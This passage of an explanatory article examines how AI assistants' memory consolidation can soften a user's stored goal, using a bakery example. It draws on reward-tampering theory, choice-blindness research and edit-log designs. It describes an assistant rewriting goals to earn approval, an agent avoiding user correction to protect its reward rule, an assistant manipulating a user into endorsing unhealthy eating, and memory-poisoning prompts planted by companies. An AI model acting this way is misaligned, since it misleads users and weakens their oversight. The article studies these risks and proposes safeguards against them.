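These results have major limitations. The users were language models, the researchers designed settings in which bad behaviour would earn approval, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse. But they found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

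Nobody appears to have shown a deployed assistant rewriting a user's goal because the new version was easier to satisfy. The closest case is an update that OpenAI withdrew, which involved flattery in conversation. Showing that an assistant rewrites goals for this reason would require successive versions of many users' notes and the scores the assistant's developer used to choose its memory system.

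### Scoring against the original wording

The obvious remedy is to judge success against the user's original wording, stored where the assistant can't change it, so that the assistant's edits don't affect its score. In the opening example, the assistant would then score higher by giving good help (15%) than by rewriting the goal as a side activity (10% at best). Developers could compare memory prompts in the same way, without waiting until 2028, because a signed lease or growing savings would show progress sooner.

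Everitt and colleagues describe a general version, in which an agent judges the future by the reward rule that applies when it chooses its action. The change is

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Here S_t is the situation at a later time t, Θ_t is the rule in force at that time, and Θ_k is the rule in force at the time k when the agent acts. (This Θ is a setting of the reward rule, whereas in a DR-MDP Θ is the set of a person's possible states of mind.) The agent can gain by changing the later rules under the left-hand expression, but under the right-hand one a changed rule adds nothing directly to the total.

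Researchers who train memory systems by reinforcement learning already use fixed standards. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to add, update and delete notes, while a second, frozen model answered questions from them. The reward depended on whether the answer exactly matched a prepared one, so the trained model could not raise its reward by making the question easier. In the paper's example, a person adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained system treated this as a contradiction and overwrote the first dog, whereas the trained one recorded both.

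Even when the correct answer is fixed, rewarding the final answer leaves the note itself largely unchecked. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) points out that such rewards don't directly constrain whether a memory is faithful or traceable to its source. *DeltaMem* (2026) checks the memory more directly, because 80% of its reward comes from comparing the updated memory with a reference version. For a stored goal, the user's own sentences could be the reference.

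Scoring the assistant against the user's original goal causes problems when the user's plans change. If the goal was to open a bakery in spring 2028 and the user postpones to autumn after losing a lease, the assistant still fails. If the user gives up the bakery for a job they prefer, the assistant can succeed only by persuading them to go back to it.

The same problem appears in the grid of rocks and diamonds. An agent that judges the future by its current rule, and foresees that a new rule would change its behaviour, has a reason to protect the current rule. Its best policy is to avoid the user, who would correct it, and gather rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its rule would never change but follows a new rule once the user supplies one. It neither seeks nor avoids corrections and ends up gathering diamonds. An assistant built this way would work on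 the bakery until the user changed the plan, then work on the new plan.

Everitt and colleagues prove this only for cases where the reward rule has no direct effect on the world outside the agent. A stored goal that the user can read doesn't meet that condition, because reading it may change what the user does.

A more flexible score would use the user's latest statement of the goal, provided the software could recognize a real change of mind. *TransMem* (2026) records each change of preference as a transition, which keeps the old preference distinct from the current one, but it relies on a language model to detect the change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. That rule would preserve the bakery goal if the user doubted it on one gloomy evening, but it would also miss a decision the user announced only once. Repetition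 can also mislead if the assistant keeps suggesting the hobby and the user keeps agreeing out of politeness.

Explicit statements are easier to learn from than hints. In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a model maintain written rules about what to remember for a simulated user and revise them after feedback. When the feedback stated the user's preference, 56.8% of the substantive revisions brought the rules closer to it. When the model had to infer the preference from questions and corrections, only 37.1% did, and 46.1% moved the rules further away. These preferences concerned which facts to keep, so a wish to give up a bakery may be easier or harder to infer.

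Even when a user explicitly changes a goal, the assistant may have caused the change. Everitt and colleagues consider scoring an agent by the rule the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Nobody can observe that rule for one person, but a company could estimate how a large group's goals would have changed by randomly giving some users an assistant that stores goals word for word and offers no opinion on them. If 12% of those users scaled down their goals within a year and 30% of the others did, the assistant's rewriting and advice would account for the extra 18 points. The company still wouldn't know which of the people who settled for a hobby would otherwise have opened a bakery.

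## How a rewritten goal can change what the user wants

A rewritten goal misstates what the user wants, but after hearing it repeated and planning around it, the user may come to want what it describes. For example, a user who says that baking as a hobby is enough may sincerely mean it, and the assistant's notes may be part of the reason. Nobody appears to have tested this over months with a real assistant and a stored personal goal. The closest evidence comes from altered survey answers, essays written with AI, counselling sessions and AI-written profiles.

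### One turn of the loop

Suppose that after a background update, the assistant's note reads "User hopes to open a bakery around 2028 and is open to earning less for a while." The user's plan hasn't changed, and they ask the assistant what to do this month.

The stored note first affects what the assistant suggests. If the goal is stored as opening a bakery by spring 2028, the assistant would probably bring up leases and loan applications. If it is stored as hoping to open one around 2028, a weekend pastry course is a reasonable suggestion, and the assistant may not mention leases. The user can judge whether the course is a good idea but can't see what the assistant left out.

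The assistant then repeats the note as the user's own view: "Since you're hoping to open around 2028, there's no rush." *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on chatbots and self-knowledge, describes a similar effect. If Claude tells someone they were brave to have an uncomfortable conversation at work, it gives them an interpretation they might not have reached alone. The bakery user may likewise start to think of the date as flexible.

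Next, the user speaks and acts in those terms. They type "If it's only around 2028, can the loan wait?" and put off the application. The delay can hurt them even if they want the bakery as much as ever, because they may not be able to open in spring without the loan.

At the next consolidation, the user's own sentence about "around 2028" and a month without any mention of leases both support the weaker note. In the *HaluMem* test, the user had never confirmed the planted claims, but here a provenance link would lead to words the user typed. Only the older sentences would show that the assistant used the phrase first.

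### A small model of the loop

Let u be the strength of the user's goal and r the strength of the stored version, both on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier for drift. If the record stays fixed and each repetition closes a fraction a of the gap between them, the arithmetic is the same as for drift, and after n repetitions the user's goal has strength

$$u_n = r + (1-a)^n (u_0 - r)$$

If we assume the user starts at 0.95, the record is at 0.70 and a is 0.1, the user is at about 0.79 after ten repetitions.

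Suppose the user would object to any note that differs from what they want by more than 0.1. They would reject this note at the start, when the gap is 0.25, but accept the same note after nine repetitions, when the gap has fallen just below 0.1. Their later approval is sincere, but the rewrite partly caused it, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on asking the user.

A real record would also follow the user. If it closes a fraction b of the gap each time, the two meet at

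$$\frac{b\,u_0 + a\,r_0}{a+b}$$

where r₀ is the record's starting strength. With a and b both at 0.1, they meet at 0.825. If the record corrects itself five times as fast as the user adapts (b = 0.5), they meet at about 0.91, so an assistant that responds quickly to what the user says does much less harm.

The result is worse if every rewrite also softens the note slightly. With a and b at 0.1 and an extra loss of 0.01 per rewrite, the note and what the user wants never settle. The gap between them approaches 0.05 and stays there, while both fall by 0.005 per rewrite, or 0.06 in a year of monthly rewrites. Comparing the note with what the user currently wants would show the same small gap after two years as after five, even though both had kept falling.

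The model leaves out everything else that helps a person keep a goal, such as a partner who asks about the bakery or a savings account opened for it. Nobody has measured *a* for a personal goal, and it may be close to zero for some people.

### People who accept altered answers as their own

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has replaced what one chose with something else. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes presenting the other face as their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

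Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried this with politics during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. People rated 12 statements that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter covered their answers with a sheet of answers favouring the other side, then asked them to explain some of "their" answers. They corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed. For 92% of the group, the total score contradicted what they had first said, and all of them accepted it. The group's voting intention then moved 15.9 points towards the false score on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in the group whose answers were unaltered.

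The study's best-known finding is that 48% were willing to consider switching sides, but that figure includes people who were undecided before the experiment began. Only 10% moved from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other. The experimenters measured the change within minutes and then revealed the trick.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the change lasts. Participants at a Swedish university rated 12 policy statements on a tablet. The software then showed them four of their ratings, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. Some participants only confirmed each rating, while others also explained it. All of them could change a rating. Participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

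| | Experiment 1 (140 people) | Experiment 2 (232 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered ratings that people accepted | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Extra movement on altered statements, minutes later | 12.8 points | 12.1 points |
| Extra movement a week later | 4.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Accepted alterations still on the other side of the midpoint a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers on the other side a week later | 12% | 17% |

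The extra movement compared with unaltered statements is the fairest estimate of the effect, because the software randomly picked which statements to alter and the estimate includes the alterations that people caught. The 41% and 47% are more striking, but they cover only the alterations people accepted, mostly on statements where they had been less sure. A single false answer therefore has a real but modest effect after a week.

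When asked again minutes later, people who had accepted a false answer and explained it shifted their ratings about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it. An assistant that asks "What appeals to you about baking as a hobby?" may similarly lead the user to argue for a goal they never chose. But being asked for reasons doesn't seem to make people less likely to notice a false answer. In both experiments, those who had to explain corrected slightly more of the altered ratings, though the difference could be due to chance.

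Results elsewhere are mixed. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a version in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least for the moment. The feedback described moderation in a flattering way, and the paper suggests that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". A softened note such as "User is flexible about timing" is also flattering, so the user may accept it more easily than "User is wavering".

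People miss far more swaps when they have no stake in the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then justify their choice, sometimes after it had been swapped for the other reply. They missed 91% of 200 swaps. Some may have sensed that something was wrong without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports signs of this in people's pupils and behaviour. If a user feels uneasy about a rewritten goal but doesn't object, the assistant's memory will look the same as if the user had noticed nothing.

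### Writing and talking with an AI

In the choice-blindness studies, someone tampered with a record. Experiments on writing tools more closely resemble the middle step of the loop, in which the user adopts the assistant's wording.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) had people write about social media with a model that favoured or criticized it. Afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable model said social media was good for society, while views were evenly balanced among those who wrote without an opinionated model.

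Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardized testing. Those whose autocomplete favoured it ended up almost half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, so the bakery user might be affected by "around 2028" without typing it.

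The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, and their opinions again moved towards the tool's position. Most people thought the tool was balanced and hadn't influenced them. Telling them about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects and couldn't identify the cause. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the tool's arguments fresh in mind.

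Writers may also prefer the changed version. Röttger and colleagues' British participants preferred the edited AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Yet readers found the AI versions more extreme and more confident. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a participant who knew the text had departed from their original stance but didn't mind, because they could have rejected any suggestion. Another was annoyed throughout by an assistant whose positive stance clashed with theirs. An assistant that gently understates a goal will probably meet less resistance than one that contradicts it.

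An assistant can affect people's priorities without taking a position. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help people think and not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. On a values questionnaire afterwards, those who had talked with a model put more weight on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to duties to others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points larger than among those who read the list.

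That shift could make someone want the bakery more, so conversation doesn't always weaken a goal. The shift had nearly vanished by the next task, which people did without AI. A chat meant to change people's minds can have a longer effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a chatbot prompted to shift their moral judgments. Their answers changed for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. An assistant with a stored goal falls between these cases, because nobody has told it to persuade the user but it may repeat the same slanted version of the goal every week.

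### What counsellors choose to repeat

Counsellors often repeat a condensed version of what a client has said, leaving some of it out. This technique is called reflection. Carl Rogers, the psychologist who made it famous, intended it to let the client set the direction of the therapy. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed recordings of Rogers with one client and found that Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others. Most of the kinds Rogers favoured became more common as the therapy went on.

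Motivational interviewing, a counselling method often used with people who drink too much, deliberately influences what clients want by drawing out and reflecting their own reasons for changing. In a 2010 experiment by Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers, counsellors alternated within a session between this method and a neutral discussion of the client's drinking. Clients voiced more reasons for change when counsellors used motivational interviewing.

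Truax studied only one client, and neither study shows that a reflection changes what someone wants. But an assistant that stores a user's goals also selects from what the user said, and it repeats that selection for months. If it keeps the doubts from the bad week and leaves out the downside the user had accepted, the user will probably talk more about the doubts. The bakery user foresaw something like this when they asked the assistant not to let them talk themselves out of the plan.

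### AI-written descriptions and the people they describe

In a few recent studies, people compared an AI's description of them with their own view of themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), a model rated how 20 employees communicate, using 90 days of their work messages and meeting transcripts. The employees rated themselves on the same questionnaire, then reviewed the model's ratings alongside quotations from their conversations.

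The employee and the model clearly disagreed in 215 of the 411 reviews. The employee kept their own rating in 142 of these, adopted the model's in 31 and settled on something in between in 42, so they moved towards the model's rating in about a third of the disagreements. Some of the changes look like real insight. For example, one participant read the examples and concluded that they had underestimated how much they talk.

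Other changes are harder to interpret. On a five-point scale, the model rated people as more precise and structured than they rated themselves by an average of 1.69 points, which Shang and colleagues treat as a bias towards desirable traits. After seeing the model's ratings, two participants came to see themselves as more structured. They may have been too hard on themselves before, as one of them said, or they may have absorbed the model's bias, and their later agreement with the model isn't enough to tell which.

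*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a similar test about values, which are closer to goals. Twenty people compared a chart of their own survey answers with one that a model had inferred from their chats, and 5 preferred the model's. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports that people benefited from using the system to notice patterns in how they talked, such as hedges and recurring worries. Even an imperfect summary could show them something they might change. Someone who has mentioned flour suppliers forty times but never a lease might learn from a summary that they enjoy baking more than they want to run a shop.

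People don't always accept a more flattering version of themselves. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote people's first-person accounts of their difficulties in a more constructive light. Participants felt the new texts were closer to the person they hoped to be but less true to who they currently were, by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale. Some toned down wording that was too assertive or positive for how they felt.

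*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) is the study closest to stored goals. Participants reflected on their past year, then either wrote three goals themselves or retyped, word for word, three that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. They rated how committed they were to each goal and how much it felt like their own. The paper concludes that AI-written goals undermine the motivation they are supposed to create. So a rewritten goal might leave the user less committed to any version of the plan, rather than persuade them to adopt the new one. However, these participants received complete goals in a single session, and a user whose assistant rewrites a goal one clause at a time may not realize that the words are no longer their own.

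### Whether a goal held for years resists

A person who has saved for a bakery for two years is very different from a student rating a school policy on a tablet. In the Swedish experiments, people were more likely to correct an altered answer when they held the opinion firmly and confidently. In the 2010 election study, about half of those whose voting intention didn't follow the false score cited their ideology or past votes. A long-held goal has similar support from memories, money spent and other people who know about it.

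A simple change to the model represents this. Suppose that between repetitions the user also recovers a fraction h of the distance back to their original 0.95, because they pass a favourite bakery or check their savings. If the record stays at 0.70, the user settles at

$$\frac{a\,r + h\,u_0}{a+h}$$

With a and h both at 0.1, that is 0.825, and with h at 0.3, it is about 0.89. The record then has a limited effect, however often the assistant repeats it. The danger is greatest for goals with little support outside the assistant, such as a plan to write a novel that the user has discussed with nobody else.

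The choice-blindness studies altered an answer once and never mentioned it again. Repetition works against fading, so the fading they found over a week doesn't reliably predict what happens with a note that comes up every few days. Even a single suggestion can last. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, experimenters falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and they were still eating less egg salad four months later. But a suggestion about a childhood illness is hard to check, while most people can remember whether they want a bakery.

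These experiments also made much larger alterations than a typical rewrite does, turning agreement into disagreement. The election study found no difference in size between the alterations people corrected and those they missed, although it seems natural that people would miss smaller changes more often.

An experiment on a different task has tested something like the complete loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. Their slight initial bias towards "sad" disappeared with practice. Other participants then saw the answers of an AI that had learned from people's judgments and exaggerated the bias. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. The experiment shows that an AI can amplify a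 small human bias and pass it back to people. But people have little stake in the average mood of 12 faces, so it is weak evidence about how much a personal goal would change.

### When the influence is objectionable

People change one another's goals all the time. A friend who tells the bakery user that the plan will use up their savings is trying to change what they want, and there's nothing wrong with that, because the user hears the argument, knows who is making it and can argue back. When an assistant rewrites its note in the background, the user doesn't know there is an argument to answer.

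Whether the user chose the change also matters. If the user became ill and asked the assistant to help them care less about the bakery, regular reminders of smaller pleasures would be helpful. The same reminders are objectionable if they result from a memory consolidation the user never saw, and worse if they serve someone else, such as a provider that earns more from daily planning sessions than from an opened shop. Outsiders may also plant false memories in an assistant, and a planted goal could then be mistaken for the user's own.

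One test is to explain to the user what happened and see whether they object. If they are angry, the influence was probably wrong. If they don't mind, the result is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have come too late to undo the influence. In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, telling people about the tool's bias immediately after they had used it didn't reverse the shift in their opinions.

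In a sharper example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health, so it does that and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end she is truly satisfied and endorses what it did, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. For instance, someone who hates exercise might be glad after a month that a trainer kept pushing. Both people approve in the end, so judging these cases requires knowing how the change came about and whether the person had agreed to it.

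A useful explanation would therefore show the bakery user their original three sentences and tell them that the assistant weakened the goal before they did. This would give them a reason to reconsider, whereas asking "You now want to bake as a hobby, is that right?" only invites them to confirm what they want now.

### The EU's ban and the developers' own rules

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

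A company that deliberately rewrote users' goals to sell more planning sessions, and hid this from them, could fall under the ban. Accidental softening almost certainly wouldn't. The Act doesn't require an intention to cause harm, but a model that paraphrases "by spring 2028" as "around 2028" is hardly using a purposefully manipulative technique. Harm would also be difficult to prove. The Act counts serious damage to someone's finances, but a user who gives up on a bakery may end up richer, despite losing the life they had planned. A regulator would also have to show that the user would have gone ahead without the rewrites, and many people give up such plans on their own.

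The developers' published rules set a lower bar. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and omission as possible forms of steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

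These rules mainly concern what a model does to someone in conversation, and an assistant could follow them at every step of the loop. The background model only condenses notes, the model in the chat gives honest advice based on the note it receives, and neither has an agenda. Even the disclosure test fails here. Claude could willingly tell the user that it suggested the pastry course because they hope to open around 2028, but it couldn't tell them that they had once written "by spring 2028" if its context held only the newer wording.

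## Edit logs and the user's view of changes

An assistant can't quote "by spring 2028" back to the user unless the software has kept those words. An *edit log* would keep them by recording each change to a stored goal, with the old text, the new text, the date, the reason and the conversation behind the change. It should also state whether a person or a model made the change. The log needs the user's original wording too, because the first note may leave something out.

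### Three entries for the bakery goal

Suppose the user typed the three sentences about the bakery on 9 January 2027, and the log keeps them word for word at the top. The software adds an entry whenever the note changes. All the entries here are invented.

| | January entry | July entry | November entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 January 2027 | 3 July 2027 | 20 November 2027 |
| Old text | None | User wants to open their own bakery by spring 2028 and accepts two years of lower income. | User wants to open their own bakery by autumn 2028 and accepts two years of lower income. |
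| New text | User wants to open their own bakery by spring 2028 and accepts two years of lower income. | User wants to open their own bakery by autumn 2028 and accepts two years of lower income. | User hopes to open a bakery around 2028 and is open to earning less for a while. |
| Reason | User stated a goal. | User lost a lease and postponed. | Updated to match user's current priorities. |
| Conversation | 9 January, the three sentences | 3 July, "The lease fell through, so it'll have to be autumn 2028." | None |
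| Changed by | Model, during the chat | Model, during the chat | Model, in a background consolidation |

The January entry includes the original wording, and only from that can the user see that the sentence about bad weeks was left out of the note. Comparing old text with new wouldn't show the omission, because the note had no earlier version.

The July entry lets the user check that only the date changed and that the change was based on something they typed. If they had meant only that one lease was gone and still hoped for spring, they could see from the quotation that the assistant had misread them.

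The November entry is the worrying one. The firm date has become "around 2028", "wants" has become "hopes", the bakery is no longer "their own", and two years has become "a while". The stated reason mentions the user's priorities, but it isn't based on any conversation. Software could flag an entry like this without judging the wording, by checking whether a model changed a goal when the user hadn't said anything.

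If the consolidation had relied on the evening when the user called the whole idea stupid, the conversation field would identify that chat, and the user would see that the new note rested on the kind of remark they had asked the assistant to disregard. The field could also show that a note came from someone other than the user. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), Microsoft researchers found more than fifty prompts that companies had embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember those companies as trusted sources or recommend them first. A note that came from such a button would have a web page as its source instead of a chat.

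The reason for a change matters most when the software is resolving a supposed contradiction. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an OpenAI FAQ that gives "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle" as an example of contradictory memories. But the first is a goal and the second is a setback, and a runner with a sprained ankle may still intend to run. Likewise, a user who loses a lease may still want the bakery. If a system dropped the bakery goal for this reason, a log entry reading "Removed: contradicted by lost lease" would give the user something specific to object to.

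### Four kinds of record

A full log differs from three simpler records. The right-hand column shows what a user who looked in December 2027 would learn from each.

| Record | What it holds | What the user would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Current summary | The present text, or an overview of it | The assistant thinks they hope to open around 2028. |
| List of sources | Items that contributed to one reply | The advice about a pastry course drew on a stored note, and perhaps on an old chat. |
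| Version history | Successive texts with their dates | "By autumn 2028" became "around 2028" on 20 November. |
| Full edit log | All the texts, the original wording, the reasons, the conversations and who made each change | A background model made that change without a statement from them, and the sentence about bad weeks was missing from the start. |

A list of sources shows what a reply was based on, but not what a stored note was based on. It can still expose a rewrite if the January chat is one of the sources and the user happens to open it and read their own sentence. A version history is much better, but it begins with the first note, so it doesn't show anything the model left out of that note.

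### What ChatGPT shows its users

ChatGPT has a memory summary, sources and, for some users, a version history. OpenAI warns on its help page that the summary can leave things out, for instance because they seem less important or don't suit an overview. So if the sentence about bad weeks is missing from the summary, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT has lost it or just isn't showing it.

Users can highlight a passage and correct it, or type a change into a box, after which the summary "will update accordingly", according to OpenAI's release notes. Someone who noticed "around 2028" could fix it quickly, but OpenAI doesn't promise that later updates will keep the corrected wording. Another option, "Don't mention this again", reduces references to a piece of information without deleting its source. A user who chose it because they were tired of hearing about "around 2028" might find the softened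 goal mentioned less often, without having restored the firm one.

Sources may appear under a reply that used personal context. They can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails. Users can open them or mark them as irrelevant. OpenAI cautions that the sources may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

The version history covers saved memories (the older list of separate entries) and is available only on some plans and platforms. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a version includes a reason for the change or a link to the conversation. Its help page doesn't mention a version history for the newer memory, which ChatGPT continually rewrites. The history therefore covers entries whose wording was already fairly stable, but apparently not the memory where a goal is most likely to change.

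Users who have the option can switch back to the older list in the memory settings. This is probably worth doing for a long-term goal because ChatGPT doesn't continually rewrite that list, though other entries may become outdated.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a "security history" that shows ChatGPT users their sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings such as passkeys, with the time, location and device. There seems to be no comparable list of when ChatGPT's newer memory changed what it stores about them.

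Still, users can see more than they could in 2025. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) described a hidden summary of his past chats that he could read only by using a special prompt to make ChatGPT print it. The summary recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, and that this had come up between June and October 2024. Those dates gave a rough indication of where the information came from, but ordinary users never saw them. Willison had liked the earlier notes because he could browse them and delete the unhelpful ones, and he complained that the new feature removed that control completely.

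Google has begun to offer something similar to ChatGPT's summary page. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, Gemini users can see, edit and delete what the chatbot remembers. Google officially limits the feature to adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Android Authority, which published the article, got it working on a free account outside the country. Like ChatGPT's page, the summary shows current memories rather than a history of changes.

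### Complaints on OpenAI's forum

Some ChatGPT users have objected to the change on OpenAI's community forum. Their posts can't show how common the problems are, because they are accounts from people who care enough about memory to write at length.

In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune argued that a summary can't preserve exceptions, priorities or the user's intent as reliably as entries the user manages one by one. Another person in the thread had used saved memories to store working rules, such as how to treat uncertainty and when to patch a draft instead of rewriting it. Since the change, that person had seen more flattery and overly agreeable replies and could no longer tell which rules ChatGPT was following. A third wrote that ChatGPT recalled some saved instructions only partially and others not at all.

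One contributor wrote, "Saved Memories are the database. Memory Summary is the dashboard." The contributor imagines detailed entries about medication, follow-up dates and safety shrinking to a remark that the user has insomnia and takes something for it. The comparison is good, but it makes the database seem more reliable than it is, because the model wrote most of those entries without being asked. A list entry about the bakery is easier to inspect than a summary, but it may also be a paraphrase that leaves out a clause.

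In *Memory Summary cannot replace Saved Memories for creative work*, someone who uses ChatGPT for fiction and worldbuilding objects that summarizing can change or remove meaning. The examples include hidden foreshadowing, a character's exact way of speaking and a rule that applies only in one situation. The writer points out that an author may need to keep exactly the details the system considers less important. Much the same argument applies to an instruction like "Don't let me talk myself out of it after a bad week," which is also a rule for one situation. The writer also worries that ChatGPT will start from its own interpretation of the story and end up steering it, much like the loop in which a user adopts the assistant's version of a goal.

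In their threads, Deltarune and the fiction writer both ask for version history and for entries that the system can't edit. Deltarune calls these entries pinned memories, which ChatGPT would never rewrite, merge or abstract away. The fiction writer calls them fixed memories. Pinning the bakery user's three sentences would let a background pass read them but not edit them.

Pinned text can go out of date. After the lease falls through, it still gives spring 2028, so the user has to change it or the assistant has to store the postponement as a dated note beside it. Custom instructions already work roughly like pinned text, and 26 words would fit easily for most people, but one person in Deltarune's thread had filled that space with other rules. In *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, chiemi_baba asked how retrieval works, and a reply recommended saved memories as the safer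 place for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

In Deltarune's thread, a staff member who signed as Mark G. said that the memory summary is not intended to replace saved memories and that the two serve different purposes. That may be true of the summary as a settings page, but it doesn't quite address the complaint, which is about the background memory that the page summarizes. OpenAI presented that memory as the successor to the saved list when it announced it, and calls the list "legacy" in its release notes. One person asked whether "legacy" referred only to the old interface or to user-managed memories in general. In a later reply, staff passed the feedback to the team without answering the question.

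### Storage that keeps the earlier text

Software developers solved most of this problem for their own work long ago. A version control system such as Git stores every saved state of a text file, along with the date, the author and a short message explaining the change. It can also display the lines that changed. For the November rewrite of the bakery note, the display would look like this:

```
- User wants to open their own bakery by autumn 2028 and accepts two years of lower income.
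+ User hopes to open a bakery around 2028 and is open to earning less for a while.
```

The software developer Manton Reece noted in June 2026 that OpenClaw, the software behind the email deletions, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex keep their memory in Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks), which he called "fairly transparent". Users can read the current memory in these files, but they can see earlier versions only if someone has put the files under version control. Summer Yue could read and edit her agent's files but still wondered whether she had missed an instruction. The surrounding software should save the versions itself, because an agent with full access to Git can alter the history as well as the file.

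The memory Anthropic offers to developers of agents includes a version history. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory is a text document, and every change to it creates a version that later edits can't alter. Each version records whether the memory was created, modified or deleted, and whether the change came from a human user, a service account, a caller with an API key (a program's password) or an agent's session, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*.

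This design is close to a full log but would still leave gaps for the bakery. The record contains the new text and the author of the change, but not the reason for it. When an agent makes a change, the record lists the session but not the person who started it, so the July postponement and the November softening would both be attributed to an agent. A developer would have to open both sessions to find that the user had asked for only one of the changes. Even "a human user" may mean an employee working in Anthropic's console rather than the person whose goal it is.

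Anthropic also keeps versions for only 30 days, apart from an unspecified number of recent ones that it keeps regardless of age. That is enough to undo a recent mistake, but if an assistant rewrites a note every month, the January version the user needs is the one most likely to be gone by November. Developers can export versions to keep them longer, and these take up little space, since a hundred versions of a 20-word note total 2,000 words. There is no dedicated restore function, so a developer undoes a change by retrieving the old text and writing it back.

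In the same system, developers can attach a memory store, which is a collection of these documents, as read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's attempts to write to it. A goal in a read-only store would be the kind of pinned entry the forum users want. The agent could keep its own notes about ovens and leases in a second, editable store.

Consolidation can also preserve earlier text. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which Claude reads an agent's memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and stale or contradicted entries replaced. Claude never modifies the original store, so it stays intact even if a run fails halfway. Developers can tell Claude beforehand which content to keep unchanged. Afterward, they can review the new store, correct individual entries, and use or discard it.

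Condensing a memory into a new store is much safer than overwriting the old one. But dreams are a research preview for people who build agents, not a feature of the Claude app. A store can also hold 2,000 documents, so a reviewer could easily miss one softened sentence. The old text survives only as long as somebody keeps the old store, and Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting it after switching to the new one.

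### Rights under the GDPR

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the data companies hold about them, regardless of what a company's settings pages offer. A stored goal is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. Article 15 entitles the user to a copy of the goal, an explanation of why the company uses it and, if the company didn't collect it from them directly, any available information about its source. The company normally has a month to respond.

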